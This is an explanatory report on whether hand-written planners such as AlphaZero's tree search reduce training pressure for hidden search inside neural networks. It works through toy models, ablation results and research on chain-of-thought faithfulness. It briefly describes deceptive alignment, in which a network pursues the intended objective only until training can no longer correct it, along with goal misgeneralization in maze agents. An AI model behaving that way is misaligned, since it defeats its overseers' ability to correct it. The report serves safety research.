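# External planners and tools as a way to keep search out of neural networks

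## Search, learned networks and the places where search can run

An external planner is a human-written program that finds a course of action by generating several candidates, evaluating each and choosing based on the evaluations. Many AI systems combine such a program with a neural network. In the chess and Go system AlphaZero, the network suggests moves and estimates who is winning, while a conventional program works through the possible continuations. In other systems, a language model passes a scheduling problem to a solver or a draft proof to a proof checker. Engineers mostly adopt this arrangement because it performs better than the network alone. Some AI safety researchers see another possible benefit, which is that training may be less likely to produce a second, unreadable search procedure inside the network if a readable program already does the searching.

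### Weights, training and a forward pass

A neural network is a chain of arithmetic. Numbers that describe the input (a chess position, say, or a sentence) enter the first layer, each layer turns them into new numbers, and the last layer gives the output. Every connection between layers has a strength, called its weight. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes training as the stage in which an algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce the network's mistakes. Large models have billions of weights, and nobody sets them by hand.

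A forward pass is one run of a neural network from input to output. The weights are fixed after training, while the activations, the intermediate numbers the network computes, vary with the input. The number of layers is also fixed, which limits how many sequential steps of arithmetic a single pass can perform. A language model makes one pass for each token (a word or part of a word) it writes.

Ordinary training scores only outputs, so two sets of weights that give the same outputs on the training examples get the same score, whatever they compute internally. Most of the safety worry starts from this fact.

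### One maze, solved twice

In a small example maze, a corridor leads from the entrance to a fork. The left branch is a dead end, and the right branch leads to a second fork. From there, turning left reaches the exit in two steps, and turning right reaches it in six.

The memorized rule "go right, then left" solves this maze. A search procedure instead takes a map, lists the possible routes, follows each one on the map, discards the dead end and picks the shorter of the two that remain. Both methods produce the same walk, so an observer who saw only the walk could not tell which was used. If someone blocks the left turn at the second fork, a walker following the rule hits the wall, but the search, run again on the updated map, finds the six-step route.

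*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) uses a maze to make a related point about size. A turn-by-turn route gets longer as the maze grows, while a general path-finding procedure has a fairly short description and works on any maze.

The search needed a map and a way to score routes. The map is a world model, meaning the rules or learned predictor that tell a search what state follows from an action. The scoring method is the evaluator. Here it favors short routes that reach the exit. In other searches it may be a value network that estimates how a game will end, a reward model that predicts human ratings, or a proof checker that accepts or rejects proofs. The evaluator sets the objective of the search. If it instead scored routes by how many windows they pass, the same procedure on the same map would produce a different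 walk.

Chess has far too many continuations to list, so AlphaZero, described in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017), searches selectively. People supply the rules of the game, which serve as the world model. One network gives a probability for each available move and an estimate of the expected result. A network, or part of a network, that produces move probabilities is called a policy network. AlphaZero's network is also the evaluator, because it estimates the result. The search method is Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS), which grows a tree of possible futures from the current position and visits the branches that look promising more often. In chess, AlphaZero examined about 80,000 positions a second, against 70 million for Stockfish, the conventional program that it beat.

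AlphaZero's training also pushes the network's move probabilities towards the results of the search. This is a case of distillation, which means training a network to reproduce directly the output of a slower process. Comparisons of playing strength with and without search use Elo, a rating scale on which a 100-point lead means an expected score of about 64%, counting a draw as half a win.

### Where the search runs

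The procedure that solved the maze could run in a hand-written program around a network, in the network's activations, or in text that a language model writes. These places differ in who wrote the procedure, who can read its steps, and where its objective is located.

**External search** runs in a human-written program that calls the network for suggestions or scores, as in AlphaZero's tree search. Anyone with access to the system can print the tree and see which paths the program examined and how each one scored. They can also read the objective in the code if the scoring rule is hand-written, but when a value network assigns the scores, the tree doesn't show the reasons for them.

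In AlphaZero the program calls the network, whereas in AI agents the network calls the program. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes agents as models with access to tools such as memory, a computer interface and a web browser, which they use to pursue goals that users often state in ordinary language. The controller is the learned component that decides which goal to pass to a planner or tool, when to call it and what to do with the result. If a language model calls a route planner to find the quickest way to an address, people can inspect every step of the route-finding, but the choice of address came from the model.

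**Internal search** would run in the activations, using an algorithm that training produced, with no human author or source code. Its steps would be large arrays of numbers, and its objective would be stored unlabeled somewhere in the weights. Researchers can recover fragments of such a search. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, studied the policy network of the chess engine Leela Chess Zero with its tree search switched off. On hard puzzles with a single best line, a probe (a small model that reads information out of activations) recovered the best move two turns ahead with 92% accuracy. Interfering with the activations on that future move's target square made the network much less likely to choose the correct present move.

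Given the words "Someone who handles financial records is", the 14-billion-parameter language model Qwen-3 activates internal features for "accountant" before it writes "an". Hanna and Ameisen (2026) found in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* that switching off such features made the correct "an" less likely.

Both results show look-ahead, which means using representations of future moves to choose the current one. Search also requires comparing alternatives. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) reports evidence that Leela's network processes several possible move sequences, which brings it closer to search.

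It is also unclear what internal search would look like. The forum post *Clarifying mesa-optimization* argues against expecting a tidy tree search in the weights and predicts "a messy stack of heuristics" with some search-like abilities. It compares such a network to a chess grandmaster with one second to move, who calculates almost nothing but relies on instincts built by years of calculation. On this view, networks differ in how much they search, and no test will give a clear yes or no on whether a network is searching.

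**Search in text** happens when a language model writes out options, follows them and drops the bad ones before it answers. This written reasoning is usually called a chain of thought. People can read the steps, but the model learned the search procedure in training. Part of the objective is in the user's request, and part is in the weights that determine which options the model writes down and which it abandons.

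*The Depth Ceiling* (Xu, Jettkant and Ruis, 2026) compares how far models can trace a path in their activations and in written text. Several branches of equal length extend from a central point, and the model has to name the first node on the branch that leads to a given target. Nothing near the centre identifies the right branch, so the model has to trace the whole branch. In a single forward pass, a tiny network trained from scratch traced up to three steps, fine-tuned GPT-4o traced five, and GPT-5.4, which the researchers could only prompt with examples, traced seven. Models fine-tuned to write out the steps traced twenty, the longest distance in the experiment, after only 20 training updates. In earlier work that the paper cites, small networks trained on a mixture of short and long problems traced at least 15 steps in one pass, so the limit on unwritten tracing seems to depend largely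 on how models learn the method during training.

One reason long reasoning tends to end up in text is the structure of the transformer, the standard design for language models. Results move upward through the layers and can return to the bottom only as a written token. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) measures the longest chain of simple operations that a model can perform without passing through readable text. For Google's Gemma 3 models, the paper's upper bounds run from 4,490 operations for the smallest to 11,662 for the largest. These limits are high, and they don't show how close a model comes to reaching them.

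*An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover and colleagues, 2026) describes architectures that would loosen this constraint by feeding activations back into the model in place of words, so that long reasoning could return to a form nobody can read. The paper also quotes OpenAI's chief scientist, who put the depth of the company's frontier models, including Astra, within a factor of two of GPT-4's.

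Readable text also has weaknesses. Outsiders often cannot see it. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), OpenAI shows users only summaries of its models' reasoning, while Anthropic has offered settings for raw text, a summary or nothing. The visible text may also be a poor record of the computation. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) found that correct answers to school mathematics problems often came with invalid written steps, and more often on harder problems. *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) therefore treats whether a trace is visible and whether it reflects the internal computation as separate questions that each need their own evidence.

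### Learned optimizers and their objectives

Hubinger and colleagues call a system an optimizer if it searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for ones that score high on an objective represented inside it. The definition depends on how the system works, so a bottle cap is not an optimizer. It keeps water in a bottle, but the person who designed it did the searching. Gradient descent, the usual training algorithm, is an optimizer because it searches for weights that score well. The network it produces may sometimes be one too. They call such a network a mesa-optimizer, and a plainer term is "learned optimizer".

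Programmers choose the objective that training uses to score the network. If the network runs its own search, that search picks actions by a second objective. Nobody specifies this objective; it is whatever happened to produce good scores in training.

The paper illustrates the gap with another maze. An agent gets a reward of 1 for reaching a door and 0 otherwise, and all the doors in training are red, so "reach a door" and "reach something red" earn the same reward in every training maze. The agent is then placed in a maze with blue doors and some red objects that are not doors. It goes to a blue door if it acquired the first objective, but if it acquired the second, it crosses the maze just as skilfully and stops at a red object.

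More testing on the training mazes would not reveal which objective the agent has. Hubinger said on the podcast AXRP that behaviour on those mazes also cannot distinguish a network with an internal objective from a set of heuristics that gives the same results. Which of these training produces depends on which solutions the training procedure tends to reach first. The case that worries Hubinger most is a network that takes its own training into account and pursues the intended objective only until training can no longer correct it.

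Experiments have since produced the milder failure. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then offered it a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It went for the gem 89% of the time. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained maze agents on objects such as a red cross and tested them on pairs of other objects. These agents tended to choose by shape more than colour, the opposite of the earlier result. Their choices were also fairly consistent. In about 90% of the pairs held back for checking, a single score per object predicted which of the two an agent would reach more often, although nothing in training had required such a ranking. The reward alone evidently does not determine what an agent will pursue outside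 training.

Neither experiment established that the agents search internally. A simple learned tendency to head for yellow things would explain the gem result, so keeping search out of a network would not by itself prevent a wrong goal. Search would make a wrong goal more dangerous, because a system that searches can find another route when the familiar one is blocked. Hubinger and colleagues assume that search gives a system enough structure to have a coherent objective, but say it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for that.

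### The design principle

The 2019 paper briefly discusses "hard-coded optimization" as a possible remedy, with MCTS as its example. The principle that follows is to put the search in a program that people wrote and can read, and to use the network only for what that program needs. A hidden search inside the network, with a hidden objective, would then do less to improve the network's performance in training.

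Hubinger and colleagues wrote only that explicit search "might" reduce the benefit of learned optimizers, and they offered theoretical considerations but no experiment. In their version, the network still supplies the objective function, so people could read the search, but its goal would still come from training.

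## The argument that outside search removes the pressure to learn it inside

The 2019 paper's paragraph on hard-coded optimization relies on several of the paper's earlier claims and on an unexamined assumption about how two searches combine.

### The steps of the argument

Hubinger and colleagues use bits of "optimization power" to measure how much selection a task demands. One bit halves the set of possible policies (complete rules for acting), so picking one policy from 1,024 takes ten bits. Something has to rule out enough of the bad policies to guarantee a given level of performance, and they hypothesize that this always takes some minimum number of bits.

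Training can do the work in advance by selecting a network full of well-tuned rules of thumb, or it can select a network that searches for a good action in each situation it meets. Tic-tac-toe needs no search at run time, because a few simple rules play it perfectly. Chess, Go and shogi have far too many positions for that, and the best programs for them in 2019 added a hand-written tree search. The paper suggests that a plain network that learned to play chess well without this addition would plausibly have to carry out something like a tree search internally.

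Training favors an internal search only if that search improves the score. If a hand-written program already does the searching, an internal search improves the score less, so training is less likely to produce one.

One forum commenter applied this reasoning to AlphaGo, AlphaZero's predecessor. The commenter could not prove that AlphaGo's network contained no planner of its own, but saw no incentive for one, since the system already had a planner. (The commenter also doubted that this type of network could manage such a complicated task, which is a separate reason.)

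The argument's weak point is the inference that a network benefits less from internal search because it needs it less. Ordinary training keeps rewarding any improvement even after the network has what it needs, so internal search may still be worth learning when it is no longer necessary. That depends on how much it adds when the outside search is already running.

### A toy model of the pull towards internal search

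The paper includes a small mathematical model of when training should favor internal search. It has four quantities:

- N is the number of different situations, or instances, that the environment contains. Each one requires a completely different policy.
- P is the total optimization power of training, in bits. It is roughly proportional to the number of training steps.
- x is the number of bits the network contributes by searching each time it faces an instance.
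- f(x) is the number of bits of training it takes to produce a network that can search that well.

After paying for the search, training has P − f(x) bits left for tuning the network's rules of thumb. It has to spread them over all N instances, so each instance gets (P − f(x))/N. The bits from internal search are not divided in this way, because the search runs afresh in every instance and works only on that one. The total for each instance is therefore

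(P − f(x))/N + x

and the model assumes that training picks the x that makes this total largest, with f(x) no greater than P.

As a hypothetical example, let P = 1,000, N = 100 and f(x) = 5x². A network with no internal search gets 1,000/100 = 10 bits of tuning per instance. A network with x = 10 uses 500 bits of training on its search, which leaves 5 bits of tuning per instance, but the search adds 10, for a total of 15. The total for any x is 10 − 0.05x² + x, which is highest at x = 10. Each further bit of search removes about 0.1x bits of tuning per instance, so more search raises the total only until x reaches 10.

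The same search is less worthwhile in a less varied environment. With N = 20, the best x is only 2. As N grows, the tuning term shrinks towards zero while x does not, so the paper predicts that diverse environments will favor learned optimizers.

Hubinger and colleagues call this a toy model with "many questionable simplifying assumptions", and readers questioned several of them in comments on *Conditions for Mesa-Optimization* (2019), the forum version of this part of the paper. The model treats the cost of learning to search as independent of N, on the grounds that search is a general procedure that looks much the same everywhere. One commenter called this "blatantly false". A good search usually has knowledge of its domain built in, and many computational problems that are hard in general become easy for an algorithm that exploits their structure. A co-author conceded that the independence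 is only relative, but expected environments to differ mainly in how much optimization they need. The commenter had the opposite intuition, and they did not resolve the disagreement.

Another reader pointed to GPT-2, an early language model that handled many tasks with the same policy of predicting the next word. When tasks share a policy, tuning for one also helps with the others, so dividing by N overstates how thinly training is spread across them. In such systems, the pressure to learn internal search should be weaker than the formula implies.

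### Adding an outside search to the model

The paper's formula has no term for outside search, so this report adds one as its own illustration, using the same invented numbers. Let e be the number of bits that an external search contributes in each instance without requiring any training. The outcome depends on how e and x combine.

Suppose first that the contributions of the inside and outside searches add up, so that the total is 10 − 0.05x² + x + e. The outside search then raises the total by the same amount whatever x is, so the best x is still 10. The system performs better, but the training pressure to build a search inside the network is unchanged.

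If the two searches duplicate each other, only the stronger one counts, and the total is 10 − 0.05x² + max(x, e). A network that leaves all the searching to the program has x = 0 and a total of 10 + e. A network that ignores the program does best with x = 10, for a total of 15. The best x therefore drops from 10 to 0 once e exceeds 5. The outside search can displace a stronger internal one because the internal one uses up training. The threshold is higher in more varied environments, rising from 5 bits to 7 with N = 140.

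The searches could also help each other. A chess network that sees a few moves ahead might give the tree search better moves to consider, which would reduce the effort wasted on bad branches. Adding a term of 0.05·x·e for this effect makes the total 10 − 0.05x² + x + e + 0.05·x·e. An outside search with e = 8 raises the best x to 14, so adding the planner increases the pressure to search internally.

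| How the two searches combine | Best x with e = 8 | Total bits per instance |
|---|---|---|
| They add up | 10 | 23 |
| They duplicate each other | 0 | 18 |
| They help each other | 14 | 27.8 |

Without outside search, the best x is 10 and the total is 15. The design principle therefore works if outside search substitutes for internal search, which a planner described as "strong" may or may not do.

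Another way to preserve the principle is to stop training when performance is good enough. Suppose the internal and external searches add up, the network starts with no internal search, and the developers stop at 15 bits per instance. With e = 5, the system reaches that target without any internal search. With e = 3, it needs only about 2.3 bits of internal search. But if developers with the 5-bit planner raise their target to 20, which is the most the system can reach, it again needs 10 bits of internal search. Developers who compete on performance have a reason to keep raising the target.

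When the planner is added may matter too. Hubinger and colleagues point out that gradient descent improves a network in small steps, so it can reach a learned optimizer only along a path on which performance improves more or less steadily. In the duplicating case with e = 6, a network that starts without internal search has no such path, because a weak search of 3 bits would use up 0.45 bits of tuning and add nothing to the better search the program already does. A network that already has x = 10 would eventually raise its total from 15 to 16 by giving up its search, but the total would first fall to 14.2, so gradient descent does not take it there. On these numbers, a planner keeps internal search from forming if it is present from the start of training, but attaching one to a finished network does not remove a search that is already there, even if training continues.

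An outside planner also replaces only the work it does. The paper's paragraph refers to explicit optimization "that is relevant for the task", and real systems face many tasks. Hubinger and colleagues argue elsewhere in the paper that predicting people may encourage learned optimizers, because people often act by weighing options, and a network that can model this may be able to reuse the same machinery for its own choices. A route planner attached to a language model would take over finding routes but would not remove the pressure that comes from predicting people.

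### Transparency via architecture

David Dalrymple, an AI safety researcher who writes online as davidad, later made a fuller case for engineered optimization. He had searched the literature for systems in which engineers built an optimization algorithm into a neural network and the network learned to use it through training. In one common design, the network's output specifies a mathematical problem and a conventional solver finds the solution. The solver also passes the error signal backwards, so training can adjust how the network specifies the problem. People wrote the solver and can read it, even though it sits among the network's layers.

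Dalrymple's interest began with an objection to the 2019 paper. Some people argued in 2019 that if search at run time were as useful as the paper claimed, engineers should have been adding it on purpose, and they took the apparent lack of such systems as evidence against the paper. Dalrymple thought a trend towards building them would count in the paper's favor. Such a trend would also make it more plausible that larger general-purpose networks will learn to search by accident.

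The safety argument for external search is that people can better understand and control an optimizer they engineered. Dalrymple called this "transparency via architecture" and listed it among a few public ideas for dealing with deceptive alignment, in which a network behaves as intended only until training can no longer correct it. Other ideas on the list relied on inspecting a trained network or on adversarial training.

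The argument holds only if using an engineered optimizer does not sacrifice task performance. If it does, training still favors a network that develops its own optimizer. ∂-Explainer, one of the systems Dalrymple collected, suggests that this condition can be met. It places a solver for a type of logical constraint problem on top of a language model with 110 million parameters. The combination did far better than the older solver-based method alone, noticeably better than the language model alone, and slightly better than a language model with 340 million parameters.

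That result is encouraging about performance, but the condition is too weak for Dalrymple's purpose. In the toy model, outside search that simply adds to internal search sacrifices no performance, yet it leaves the incentive to search internally unchanged. The incentive remains if adding an internal search to the engineered system would still improve its score, however well the system does against a plain network. ∂-Explainer's scores don't show whether such an addition would help.

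Dalrymple wrote that hard-coding an optimizer "certainly doesn't rule out learned optimization" and would be one part of a set of safety measures. Dalrymple also expected work on hard-coded optimizers to speed up both safe and unsafe AI, though safe AI somewhat more, and was not confident enough to recommend it as a research direction.

### Objections and replies

In the 2019 forum discussion, Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, asked how writing the search by hand helps if the network still learns the objective. One reply was that the proposal might prevent learned optimizers from arising, but that it isn't meant to align the objective the network passes to the outside search.

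Mikulik, a co-author of the paper, gave a more positive answer. In *All of Vlad Mikulik's Comments + Replies*, Mikulik wrote that the main benefit of hard-coding search is access to the objective. People who write the search know which part of the system supplies the objective, so they can train that part directly towards scores they have chosen, or force the objective to take a certain form. With a learned search, they would first have to work out which of an enormous network's weights represent the objective. Mikulik added that the learned objective might still be badly wrong in situations unlike those in training. Shah replied that this made sense.

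This seems to be a better argument for external planners than the argument from incentives, since knowing where the objective is helps even if the pressure to search internally falls only a little. But it depends on Mikulik's assumption that the parts learn as intended, with no additional optimizer forming inside them. If the part that supplies the objective also runs a search, people know which part to inspect but still face the original problem of search inside a neural network. In a separate discussion, Shah questioned whether internal search matters to the risk at all, since a network can competently pursue the wrong thing without it.

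Other objections dispute the premise that hard tasks need search. A commenter on *Conditions for Mesa-Optimization* argued that a large enough network with enough training could play chess well using "a very large bundle of learned heuristics". Search generalizes well only when a system can accurately identify its options, predict their consequences and judge how good those are. AlphaZero's search uses the exact rules of the game. OpenAI Five and AlphaStar played the video games Dota and StarCraft well without hand-written search.

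One of the paper's authors replied that AlphaZero's network without its tree search is very good but not superhuman, at about the level of an International Master, the title below grandmaster. The author suspected that the network already does some search internally and would have to do more to match the full system. Another participant proposed a game for which heuristics look hopeless. Players take turns adding the letter A or B to a string, and after each turn a cryptographic function scrambles the result. After ten turns, the first bit of the string decides the winner. The scrambling leaves no visible pattern for heuristics to use, so a player has to try out the continuations. The critic accepted the example and restricted the claim to "realistic" tasks, but admitted having no definition of them.

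*Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search* (2022) sides with the critic, arguing that search inside a network uses computation inefficiently. It allows for exceptions where training strongly favors simple solutions. Evolution had to fit the instructions for a brain into a small genome, which favors compact, general procedures such as search. Current networks have far more parameters than they need and face no such bottleneck, although training spread over many machines with slow connections might create one. The researcher John Wentworth replied that training is more likely to select for search because general-purpose heuristics exist and search has a recursive structure.

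Hubinger and colleagues concede part of this. In 2019, developers of many models used vastly more computation to train a model than to run it, and Hubinger and colleagues expect such training to produce well-tuned heuristics. They also expect that penalizing running time would discourage learned optimizers and that penalizing description length would encourage them. If the critics are right about most tasks, the design principle does no harm, but it removes little pressure to learn search.

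The commenter who defended heuristics also argued that however good a network is, engineers can get a better player by adding a small hand-written tree search on top, so the best system at any level of computing power will probably combine the two. This helps Dalrymple's condition, because it means that engineered search should stay competitive. But it stays competitive because search keeps improving an already strong network, and in the toy model, outside search does not reduce the pressure to learn search inside when the benefits of the two simply add up. The author replied in that thread that heuristics do well, optimization does better, and performance keeps improving with more optimization. If so, adding an outside search may never remove the benefit of further optimization.

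Search added only after training also cannot affect what the network learned in that training. AlphaZero is a better test of the principle because its tree search runs throughout training, though that training also pushes the network to reproduce the search's results.

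## How AlphaZero trains a network to imitate its own tree search

AlphaZero's tree search chooses every move in its training games, so the argument from incentives suggests that training puts little pressure on the network to learn a search of its own. But training the network to imitate the search's results increases that pressure.

### One search, step by step

The search builds a tree in which each node is a position and each branch is a move. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, described the procedure in 2017 for AlphaGo Zero, the Go program that AlphaZero extends to other games. For each move from a position, the search program stores four numbers:

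- P, the prior: the probability that the policy network gave the move.
- N, the number of times the search has tried the move.
- W, the sum of the evaluations of the positions it reached that way.
- Q, the average evaluation, W/N. It runs from −1 for a certain loss to +1 for a certain win, from the point of view of the player choosing the move.

A simulation is one trip down the tree and back:

1. **Selection.** From the current position, the program takes the move with the highest value of Q + cP√(ΣN)/(1 + N). ΣN is the total number of visits to all moves from that position, and c is a constant that sets how much the search explores. The program repeats this at each position until it reaches one that is not yet in the tree.
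2. **Expansion.** It adds the new position to the tree, with a branch for each legal move. N, W and Q start at zero, and the network supplies P.
3. **Evaluation.** The same forward pass gives v, the network's estimate of the result. If the game has ended, the rules give the result instead.
4. **Backup.** The program retraces its path, adding 1 to N and v to W for each move it took. The sign of v flips at every turn, because a good position for one player is bad for the other.

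Earlier versions of AlphaGo also played each new position out to the end of the game with a fast, crude policy. AlphaGo Zero dropped these playouts, so every evaluation in its tree comes from the network unless the game is over.

In a made-up example, moves A, B and C have priors of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and c is 1. After 16 simulations, the moves have 6, 9 and 1 visits and average values of 0.16, 0.40 and 0.35. Their selection scores are 0.50, 0.52 and 0.55, so the next simulation tries C, even though it has the lowest prior. If the network evaluates the new position at 0.25, C's average falls to 0.30 and its score to 0.44, so the following simulation tries B.

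After its simulations finish, the program chooses a move by visit count. A single overestimate can give a move a high average value, but a move gets many visits only if it keeps looking good as the search examines the replies. In training, AlphaZero ran 800 simulations per move and picked moves at random in proportion to their visits. In matches, it played the most visited move.

### The training loss

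Each position from a finished game becomes a training example with two targets. One is π, the share of visits that each move received in the search. The other is z, the result of the game: −1 for a loss, 0 for a draw and +1 for a win. The network's own outputs for the position are its move probabilities p and its estimate v. Silver and colleagues train the network to minimize

(z − v)² − π·log p + c‖θ‖²

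The first term penalizes wrong predictions of the result. The second is the cross-entropy, which is small when p gives high probability to the moves that the search visited most. The last term is regularization, which penalizes large weights (θ). Its c is unrelated to the c in the selection rule. For chess, training ran for 700,000 steps of 4,096 positions each, on 44 million games.

Suppose that after 100 simulations, A, B and C have 20, 70 and 10 visits. The network favored A, but the search found that B was better. With natural logarithms, the cross-entropy is

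−(0.2·log 0.6 + 0.7·log 0.3 + 0.1·log 0.1) = 0.102 + 0.843 + 0.230 ≈ 1.18

A network that predicted the shares 0.2, 0.7 and 0.1 exactly would still have a cross-entropy of 0.80, because the visits are spread over more than one move. Training can remove only the other 0.37. The gradient step lowers the network's raw score for A, raises its score for B by the same amount and leaves its score for C unchanged.

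The network can remove that 0.37 only by predicting the search's result before the search runs. Training therefore rewards the network for absorbing the search, the opposite of what the safety argument expects.

In the previous section's toy model, an outside search can weaken the pressure because its bits count towards the same total as the network's own. AlphaZero's loss has no such total. It scores p and v as the network outputs them, before the search improves on them, so the search does not lower the network's loss on a position. The search also sets a harder target than the network would otherwise have. AlphaZero dropped AlphaGo Zero's one test of the combined system, which let a new network generate training games only if it won more than 55% of its games, with search, against the current best.

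The training target also changes as the network learns. Once the network prefers B, later searches favor B from the start and spend their simulations further down the tree, where they may find something else the network missed. Training keeps pushing the network toward the search's results as long as the search can improve on the network's guess.

Some of the gap between p and π comes from random noise that the program adds to the priors at the top of the tree so that it tries unusual moves. No network can predict this noise. More importantly, the loss rewards correct predictions however the network makes them. The network could recognize a pattern that usually favors moves like B, or it could work through the replies in its activations. Leela's policy network shows signs of such look-ahead.

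The network also doesn't learn everything the target contains. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, collected 8,648 chess puzzles that Leela's policy network gets wrong even though the correct move ranks first at an intermediate layer. They then ran the search from Leela's training procedure on these puzzles to see what targets it would have produced. On average, the search put 93.1% of its visits on the correct move, which was the most visited move in 99.4% of the puzzles. These positions probably never came up in training, but if they had, the loss would have favored the correct move. The errors therefore come from what the network learned, not from a badly chosen objective.

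### Expert iteration and regularized policy optimization

This design is meant to make the network absorb the search. Anthony, Tian and Barber introduced the same cycle a few months before AlphaGo Zero in *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search* (2017). They called it expert iteration and applied it to the board game Hex. A tree search is the slow expert, and a neural network is the fast apprentice that learns to imitate it. The network then guides the next round of search, which makes the search stronger. Anthony and his coauthors compare this to the way people's intuitions improve through repeated deep study.

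*Policy Gradient Search* (Anthony, Nishihara and colleagues, 2019) points out that a search alone learns nothing that carries over to other positions, whereas a network generalizes. An engineer who wants past searches to help in new positions therefore has a strong reason to distill them into a network.

Grill, Altché and colleagues (2020), in *Monte-Carlo Tree Search as Regularized Policy Optimization*, worked out what the visit shares represent mathematically. They show that the shares approximate the probabilities y that maximize

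q·y − λ·KL(p, y)

Here q lists the search's average values for the moves, so q·y is the value a player can expect when choosing moves with probabilities y. KL is a standard measure of how far apart two distributions are. The removable 0.37 in the example is also a KL divergence, taken in the other direction. The formula thus favors high-value moves but penalizes departures from the network's priors. The penalty's weight λ equals c√N divided by (N + the number of available moves), where N is now the total number of simulations, so λ shrinks as the search gets longer.

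In the three-move example, λ is about 0.097 after 100 simulations, and average values of 0.16, 0.40 and 0.35 would produce roughly the 20, 70 and 10 visits given above. If those values stayed the same for 10,000 simulations, λ would fall to 0.010 and about 96% of the visits would go to B. The part of the cross-entropy that training could remove would rise from 0.37 to about 1.0, so the larger outside search would give the network more to learn.

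Small searches produce poor training targets for a different reason. Grill and colleagues note that after a simulation discovers a very good position, many more simulations may be needed before the visit counts reflect it. With few simulations, each move's share of the visits is also a coarse fraction, and moves that the search never tried get no improved target. Their variant of AlphaZero computes the best y directly from the values, and it reliably outperformed the original, with the largest benefit when simulations were few. Using this exact solution as the training target would give the network a more accurate record of the search's findings, so improvements like this probably increase the pressure on the network to absorb the search.

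### The MuZero ablations

Researchers can remove parts of a system (ablation) to measure how much of its skill comes from imitating the search. *On the Role of Planning in Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues, 2020) reports ablations of MuZero, a successor to AlphaZero. MuZero searches in the same way but learns its own world model, whose internal states people cannot read.

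The experiments used eight tasks: the Atari games Ms. Pacman and Hero, a toy version of Pacman with changing mazes, the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, Go on a 9×9 board, and three control problems with simulated bodies. MuZero uses its search to produce policy targets and to choose moves during both training and final evaluation. The variants keep only some of these uses. They replace the full search for policy targets with a search that looks one step ahead, and the search for choosing moves with the policy network alone. A score of 0% corresponds to an untrained network and 100% to the full system.

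| Variant | Policy targets | Moves in training | Moves in evaluation | Median score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-Step | One step ahead | Network | Network | 46.7% |
| Data | One step ahead | Full search | Network | 66.7% |
| Learn | Full search | Network | Network | 68.5% |
| Learn+Data | Full search | Full search | Network | 90.3% |
| Full MuZero | Full search | Full search | Full search | 100% |

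Using the full search only for targets raises the median by about 22 points. Using it only to choose training moves raises the median by 20, because better moves lead the system into more informative positions. With both, the network reaches 90.3% without any search during evaluation. Most of what the search contributes on these tasks therefore ends up in the network's weights, although the scores don't show whether the network has learned rules of thumb or an internal search.

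Scores varied widely around the median. When evaluated without search, Learn+Data scored about 88% or more on six of the tasks, including Sokoban, but only 55.5% on Go and 32.6% on Acrobot, which involves swinging a jointed pendulum upright. On those two tasks, the network had learned much less of what the search could do.

In a separate test of fully trained agents, which left out Go, using search during evaluation improved performance by 7.4 percentage points. But increasing search to 625 simulations per move, far more than in training, lowered the median to 4.7 points below its level at the standard setting, possibly because errors in the learned world model build up along the imagined paths.

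Using trees only two steps deep to produce the targets gave reasonable results even in Sokoban and Go, although deeper trees did better in both. The network may still learn to look more than two steps ahead, because each round of training starts from a network already trained on earlier searches, and a shallow search can extend the foresight already in its weights.

Hamrick and colleagues published these results in November 2020 and suspected that many of the popular tasks do not demand sophisticated reasoning. Later work on chess supports that suspicion. In *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess*, Braun (2026) trained an AlphaZero-style system for two and a half days on a single machine with eight graphics processors. The network was rated about 1,658 Elo on its own and 2,456 with only 100 simulations per move. Search during play therefore added about 800 points, even though the network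 had already been trained on millions of searched games.

To make training more efficient, Braun's system favors stored positions where the search changed the network's move probabilities most, because the network has the most left to learn from them. The network also has an extra output, used only in training, that learns to predict what the search will prefer at the next move. Training this output directly rewards the network for representing a future move, although Braun does not report how much playing strength it adds.

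### Leaving out the search target

A developer who wanted to keep search outside the network could run the same tree search and delete the term −π·log p from the training loss. The search would still need priors, but they could come from a hand-written rule or all be equal, as in UCT, an older form of Monte Carlo tree search. Only the value network would then be learned.

This would avoid directly training the network to imitate the search, but the remaining target, the game's result, would still reward looking ahead. Suppose a player is slightly ahead in pieces but will lose the queen by force in four moves. A value network that counts pieces might estimate +0.3. If the player goes on to lose, the network's squared error is (−1 − 0.3)² = 1.69. A network that predicts the loss and estimates −0.9 has an error of only 0.01. Because the search chose the moves in these games, the result often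 depends on tactics the search found, and a value network that accounts for those tactics predicts the result better.

The value target is a weaker training signal, though. It is a single number for the whole game, which later mistakes by either player may have decided, whereas each position has its own policy target. Deleting the policy term should therefore reduce, but not eliminate, the pressure on the network to absorb the search.

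There is also some evidence that value networks can do well without searching. In *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law*, Neumann and Gros (2024) compared the value estimates of AlphaZero agents for Connect Four with the true results under perfect play. Larger networks were more accurate, but networks of all sizes tended to be most accurate on the positions that come up most often. These are mainly early positions, which take a conventional solver the most time. If the networks obtained their estimates by searching in their activations, we would expect them to be most accurate on late positions, which have few moves left. The pattern suggests that these small networks mostly learn the values of common positions from repetition. A chess network has far fewer chances to do that, because most positions beyond the opening are new.

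Among the MuZero variants, Data comes closest to leaving out the search target. Its policy target still uses a one-step comparison of moves, but no deeper search. The effect on performance depends on the task. In Hero and the toy Pacman game, Data did slightly better than full MuZero. In Go it scored 34.5%, compared with 55.5% for the network that also had full-search targets, and in Sokoban it scored 0%, compared with 88.1%.

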